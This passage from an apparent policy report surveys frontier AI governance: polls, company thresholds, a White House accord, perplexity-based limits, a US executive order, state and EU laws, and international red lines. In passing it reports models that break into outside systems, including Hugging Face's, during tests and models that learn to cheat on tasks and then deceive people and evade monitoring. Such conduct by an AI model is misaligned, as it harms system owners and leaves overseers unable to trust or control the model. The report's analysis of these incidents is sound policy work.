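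For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, allowing only one answer. The most common answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between countries and between government and business came next, ahead of the US government and private firms. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a lack of opinion, but some people may have meant that they distrusted every option. A new body could win over people with no opinion more easily than people who distrust all the existing options.

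International limits are popular, but less so when they would reduce U.S. control. In the AIPI poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it. Axios reports that in Fathom's survey, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. A common floor that other countries could enforce would require the United States to do this.

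These polls cover only Americans. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people in North America and Europe do. An arrangement Americans consider legitimate might therefore have less support elsewhere, particularly if it gave independent experts powers that people would rather leave with their government.

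### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike a poll, which records people's first reactions, a citizens' assembly gives a small group time to learn about a subject and discuss it. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held over four days in November 2025. The organisers, based at a Swiss university, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and political views. Even so, only about 2.5% of those first contacted were willing to take part.

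The questionnaire asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. The most common answer was the Swiss government (31%), followed by "don't know" (27%). Independent oversight bodies got 17% and technology companies 6%. After their four days, the members proposed a federal AI office and opposed letting AI make decisions in their place. But their 20 proposals ranged from schooling to copyright, so they had little time to discuss when a model is too dangerous to release.

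Another event, in Edinburgh in March 2026, brought together 99 people for a day of discussion informed by experts. The resulting recommendations, presented in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, include holding a citizens' assembly on AI.

A panel may know whom people trust without knowing how much risk they would accept. To find out, specialists could present an assembly with two ways of releasing a model, giving the estimated chance of a serious attack under each and the medical research or software repairs each would make possible. The members could then say which they preferred and why. The specialists would also need to explain how uncertain the estimates were, especially for biological attacks.

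## Agreements among the companies

When Gallup asked Americans who should make the rules for AI companies, about half liked the idea of the companies writing them together. Frontier developers have tried something like this several times since 2025, beginning with biological weapons, where their policies were already similar.

### A common biological threshold

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) described an "emerging consensus" on when a model becomes a biological danger. The Forum arrived at it by comparing its six members' policies and talking with people from companies, universities and governments. The Forum did not ask any member to change its policy.

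A model crosses the common threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. Information alone doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials, so the Forum wanted companies to use the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs more testing or more safeguards. It did not specify the safeguards.

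Each company still has to decide how much help is "significant". The Forum acknowledged this and suggested its members might try to agree on a meaning later. Another member could therefore accept the common threshold and the result of Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, published that same month, and still conclude the model had not crossed the threshold.

The members also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time. A rival's release could therefore make a new model look less dangerous under Amazon's policy but not under OpenAI's. The Forum left the choice of baseline open. Anthropic has since dropped the 2023 baseline from this threshold, so the policies now differ more on this point than when the Forum compared them.

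The companies define even "limited expertise" differently. OpenAI counts someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field as a novice, while Microsoft's policy gives a science or engineering education as an example of medium skill. The members fully agreed only that it was important to measure help for low-skilled attackers. They had no common threshold for experts or state weapons programmes.

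The Forum listed five abilities that would suggest a model had crossed the threshold, including helping someone acquire materials and carrying out biological research independently. It gave no passing scores and acknowledged that nobody yet knew which combination of evidence would be enough.

The companies had therefore agreed on which scenario to test for, but not on what result should worry them. The shared scenario still lets outside scientists design one trial that is relevant to several companies' thresholds. Active Site did this when it gave novices models from three developers.

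A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found growing agreement that policies should cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. It found less agreement on when a company may release a model with one of these abilities. The Forum left open whether to judge a model by a fixed standard or against its rivals. Comparing models with their rivals can let the total danger rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". It also wanted "inclusive public discourse" on which risks are acceptable.

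### The calls for a slower pace

By September 2026, the companies were discussing how fast AI as a whole should advance. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning about the threat to humanity, and several developers had reported models breaking into outside systems during tests.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic first published an essay warning that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the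 details needed "working through".

The most concrete proposal was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. These evaluators could learn much more than an outsider reading a published policy, but the companies had not agreed on which findings would require them to slow down.

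Amodei also ranked possible agreements between countries by difficulty. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves without people, would be harder still. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

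ABC News lists competition, the profit motive, resistance from President Trump and rivalry with China as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said OpenAI would not do so that year because it had too much safety work. Competition law may be another obstacle because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

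Competition with China limits how long a slowdown could last. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments. If American developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month each month, so a six-month lead would last a year and a two-month lead would last four months. Estimates put the leading Chinese open-weight models about two to eight months behind the American frontier, so a slowdown on these terms might be short. This calculation would be too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

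David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the whole episode was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This was a fair test of their sincerity, but a sincere company could fail it, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers without stopping its rivals.

### The White House accord

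Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the title means AI, following Trump's preferred name for the technology. The commitments are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

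The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
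3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

These terms require a company to watch for dangerous cyber abilities, but none of them sets a capability threshold, so each company decides for itself how much ability is too much. Suppose one company restricts a model as soon as it completes a simulated attack once, and another waits until its model succeeds nine times out of ten. An auditor could find that both companies' controls work as intended.

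The accord goes further than the 2024 Seoul commitments by calling for an outside auditor at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. In Seoul, companies agreed to consider the results of independent evaluators. An auditor might catch a company ignoring its own threshold, which someone reading its policy usually can't. But Mascellino reports nothing in the accord like the Seoul promise to stop, in extreme cases, if a company could not keep a model's risk below its threshold.

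The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the option of making the measures laws or regulations later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

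The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Mascellino gives no timetable for the meetings. When OpenAI proposed a common measure of AI progress in November, Altman connected it to this promise, so at least one signatory thinks the accord could lead to shared limits.

### One number for general ability

OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has never seen and look at the probability it gave to each word that came next. If it gave every correct word a 1 in 8 chance, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing at random among eight words. A lower score is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1.

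Real predictions vary from word to word, so the calculation averages them on a logarithmic scale:

perplexity = 2 to the power of the average of log₂(1/*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. Suppose it gave half of the correct words a 1 in 2 chance and the other half a 1 in 32 chance. The logarithms are 1 and 5, their average is 3, and the perplexity is again 2³, or 8. This 3 is also the average number of bits (ones and zeros) needed to store a word with the model's help, so researchers often describe a good predictor as a good compressor of text.

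Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from pretraining and that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

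The scores, called log-perplexity or loss, are on a logarithmic scale and cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, so the model typically gives the correct next piece of code a probability of about one half. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and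 other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which he expects to become less reliable.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

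Companies can agree on a limit for a single number, perplexity, more easily than on a list of dangers. To agree on a biological threshold, they need a common view of who the attacker is, what counts as help, which baseline to use and how to test it, and the Frontier Model Forum's members had settled little of this. They would then have to do the same for cyberattacks and every other danger. Measuring perplexity requires no volunteers or secret questions about weapons, and a company can accept a limit on it without admitting that its model could help a terrorist. The limit could also catch a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity reflects improvements from better methods as well as larger computers.

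But agreeing on how to measure ability is easier than agreeing on the limit. Nobody can work out from a loss of 0.7 whether a model could make a virus or take over a network, so a limit set there would be a guess. Moving the limit slightly would also gain little time. At the recent rate, models would go from 0.7 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with nearly eleven months at the earlier rate. Since perplexity does not compare models with people, somebody would also have to decide which score was too far above human ability.

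### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for doing them well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index of general ability, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives their losses.

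| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the ability score rose from 130 to 140 while loss barely changed. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A limit on loss would therefore have missed the main source of new abilities in that period.

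Kaplan's second objection is that a company could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as capable. The change would have almost no downside for the company. Outside evaluators with access to the training process might notice the change, but they would have to understand why the company had made it, which is harder than reading a score.

Kaplan's third concern is that companies limited in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Models trained this way sometimes earn the reward without doing the task properly. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Anthropic also has evidence that flaws in its training tasks contributed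 to some recent incidents. Companies would have an obvious reason to turn to reinforcement learning if pretraining were limited, but it is still a prediction that they would.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also wanted "other measurements." Kaplan named three: the general ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already begun publishing measures of the share of its research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

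Each added measure, though, would give the companies more to negotiate. They would need to decide how to test whether a model evades monitoring, which results to combine, and what to do when a model exceeds the limit on one measure but not another. The proposal would then start to resemble the list of dangers that using a single number was supposed to avoid.

### Comparing scores between companies

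Even perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. Models predict tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct word a 1 in 8 chance. The first treats the word as one token and has a perplexity of 8. The second splits it into three tokens and gives each a 1 in 2 chance. The whole word still has a 1 in 8 chance (½ × ½ × ½), but the second model's perplexity per token is only 2.

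A simple limit per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. The companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to test on the same text. OpenAI takes its test text from its private code. If OpenAI shared it, rivals could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would then be unreliable. Mowshowitz also notes that the test set is small and that at least one researcher suspects the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

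Mowshowitz suggests that companies publish their scores before solving these problems, because the trend within one company's models is informative even if nobody can compare it with another's. A speed limit could likewise restrict how much each company's own score may improve in a year. It would favour whichever company was ahead when the limit began, so the others would have reason to object.

Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. A month later, Kaplan published the loss curve after OpenAI had published its own. Each company evidently finds disclosure easier when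 its rival discloses something similar.

Companies might be able to adopt a common limit without publishing exact scores. Evaluators working inside several companies could test every model on the same secret text and report only whether it had passed the limit. The companies would still have to let the evaluators report a result even if it would delay a product.

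## Thresholds set by governments, in law and between countries

A government can hold every developer in its territory to the same threshold and punish one that ignores it, whereas developers can leave a voluntary agreement. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and the US federal government have each adopted rules for the most capable models. The rules differ in who sets the threshold, who may comment on it, whether the public can read it, and what happens when a model crosses it.

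### The classified cyber threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. A model that reaches a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

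Under the executive order, the director of the NSA makes the final determination after consulting other officials, but readers disagree about what that determination covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the director both set the standard and rule on each model. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* describes the agencies as setting the threshold together and the director as applying it.

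On either reading, nobody outside the government checks the result. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, review the assessments, because these centres don't depend on developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

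Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they cannot stop it from being classified. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." The NSA does not have to tell the developer how it assessed the model, since it shares assessments only "as appropriate".

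An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said companies could fit in a 30-day review without delaying a release.

Thirty days should be enough for the kind of test AISI runs on simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours on the hardest network, so twelve attempts in a row would take about eight days. A laboratory trial with novices, like the eight-week one in Massachusetts, would not fit in that time. The time limit hardly matters for now, because the order covers only cyber abilities. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), whose reactions Rosen and O'Brien collected, want the order to cover weapons and automated AI research too.

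The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

### A framework few people have read

The White House finished the rules for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what they contained, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

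A few companies had some influence on the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Semafor reported before a White House briefing on 4 August that all three, along with Meta, had yet to see the details, so they apparently first saw the finished version there. Companies that were not invited were still not told the details.

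Most of what the public knows comes from people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part.

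"State-of-the-art" makes the threshold relative. A model that qualifies in August might no longer qualify in December because rivals have overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The exclusion of open models is even stranger, because if two equally capable models finished training on the same day, the government would review the closed one, which its developer can still withdraw, but not the open one, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

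Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, which is sensible because a later version of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's simulated network than an earlier one. But this approach leaves out models that companies use internally for months or never release. Joe O'Brien of IAPS had asked in June for the benchmark to cover such models. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased, so a review just before release would have come too late.

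Smaller developers complained that they could not prepare for rules they had not seen, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The secrecy also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

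Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published test questions, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. That argument does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the procedure for disputing a decision or the qualifications of a trusted partner. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the White House could publish all three.

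### The shutdown of Fable 5

The strongest federal action so far relied on export controls rather than the executive order. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed a letter supporting Anthropic's objection that other models could already do the same.

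Global access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Because the two sides negotiated in private, other developers could not tell from these terms what would lead to a similar order.

The government made its next request within two weeks. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. It concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation,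 a think tank with very different politics, had already called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

OpenAI launched widely only after the government approved, which is how a licence works in practice. But two cases are too few to establish a system, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. To create a formal licence, the administration would have to rely on an existing statute or ask Congress for a new one, according to an analysis on the legal site Just Security.

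The Atlantic Council wants Congress to say which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. To issue an emergency order, the government would need written evidence of broad, continuing harm and would have to show Congress that evidence within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5, but an appeal might have if Anthropic could have shown an outside judge that rival models did the same things.

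### Tests without a threshold

CAISI, the US government's main civilian testing centre for AI, has no threshold to apply. It had agreements with five developers by May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for these tests, and experts from other agencies can take part.

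Under the agreements, CAISI assesses only what a model can do. If it finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, it tells the developer and other officials, but it cannot delay the release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require the results to be made public.

The centre has also had trouble staying independent. It changed its name in the autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Axios had reported in the spring that one director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed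 out after four days. His successor resigned after a few months.

Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The novice laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so five such trials would use almost the whole year's budget.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works for American dominance of international standards. The last two duties could make it hard for its staff to argue abroad for a strict common threshold, even if they measure models honestly.

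The Atlantic Council would still prefer that the centre, rather than the intelligence agencies, lead the government's evaluations, because the centre works under public agreements. The Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can lead to restrictions. Any tester that depends on goodwill faces this problem, and it would get worse if the tester gained the power to stop a release.

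### California and New York

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It takes effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to models above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies must meet its main requirements.

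The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

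This is half of a risk threshold because it sets the severity but not the probability. Suppose one developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that its model will contribute to such an incident, and another estimates 1 in a million. The law doesn't specify whether either chance is "material", or how small the chance must be before a developer can release its model.

California's law requires each large developer to publish a framework describing its own thresholds and safeguards, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of some catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, the framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Frontier Model Forum's members ever agreed on what counts as significant help with a biological weapon,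 they could include that definition in their frameworks, but the law would not require any of them to adopt it.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must therefore do whatever it has promised. The maximum fine for breaking that promise is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that makes an incident catastrophic.

New York now has a law much like California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE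 Act*. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) notes that large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers still write those frameworks themselves.

New York differs in having a regulator that can add detail. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Developers and the public will be able to report serious safety incidents to it. The office could perhaps require developers to state a probability, or at least to define words such as "significant".

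Neither state's law is entirely secure. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and Congress could override both laws with a national one.

### The European Union's two layers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also starts with a computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, and may argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The designation obliges the developer to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but it doesn't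 stop a release.

The difference from California is easy to calculate. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups, so its drafting was the most open of these processes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

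Under the code, every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one its model has not reached, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. After a year of consultation, the code leaves each company to choose its own thresholds, as California did, though the Commission's AI Office sees the reasoning and can object.

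These rules do little to guarantee safety. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to adapt, based mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law. The sample included tiers of risk, but METR said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could adopt something similar and have a defensible claim to be following the rules.

The EU's penalties are much larger. From August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers give it more leverage than American state regulators have when it tells a company that its tiers are too lax.

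### Two bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, goes further by trying to define how much risk is acceptable. It would require safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This rule addresses the judgement that California's law leaves to developers, but it is hard to apply. Public access to Mythos Preview might well fail on Anterola and colleagues' estimate, which assumes no benefit to defenders. Someone who expected the model to help hospitals and companies repair their software could conclude that it passes. The rule also compares totals, so a model that earned its users $100 billion and did strangers $60 billion of damage would pass.

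Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take the opposite approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It had not become law by early December. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

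The precursor traits are the important part of the bill, because a ban on superintelligence alone would have no effect until someone had built it. To work as a warning, a trait has to appear earlier, in systems that may be harmless, which is why the magazine can object that the bill would cover models people already use. If Congress narrowed the traits to exclude those models, it would risk finding out too late that a model had one. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also have to define what counts as AI building better AI, since Anthropic already estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development work.

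### Red lines between countries

A national law can't bind a foreign developer that doesn't sell in that country. Scientists have therefore tried to write red lines that every government could accept. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its makers about whether it can do any of these things.

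Their agreement shows that researchers from rival countries fear the same abilities, but testers would find it hard to apply. "Substantially" is as vague as Anthropic's "significantly", and the signatories don't say how much damage a cyberattack would have to cause. The cyber line also depends on what a system is able to do, regardless of its safeguards. On a strict reading, GPT-6.2 Astra may already have crossed that line, since the model took over a defended simulated network in every attempt. Governments that endorsed the line would then have to ban a model on public sale or justify a less strict reading.

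The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They suggested examples of red lines but left the choice to governments. With less than a month left, governments look certain to miss the deadline, because the latest proposal is for talks in 2027 on broader principles.

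The UK Prime Minister's Office announced that proposal on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it includes no capability thresholds. Britain has no frontier AI law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

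Governments have found it easier to share evidence. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 countries support. According to the Center for American Progress, its 2026 edition divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The report reviews what models can do and how well safeguards work, but deliberately recommends no policies. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a similar panel of 40 scientists, whose reports must not prescribe policy, and a yearly dialogue where governments can discuss the reports. All member states can take part, including those the Seoul commitments left out.

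Both panels could settle arguments about measurement, such as whether novices do better in a laboratory when they use a model, but neither has a mandate to decide how large an improvement is too large.

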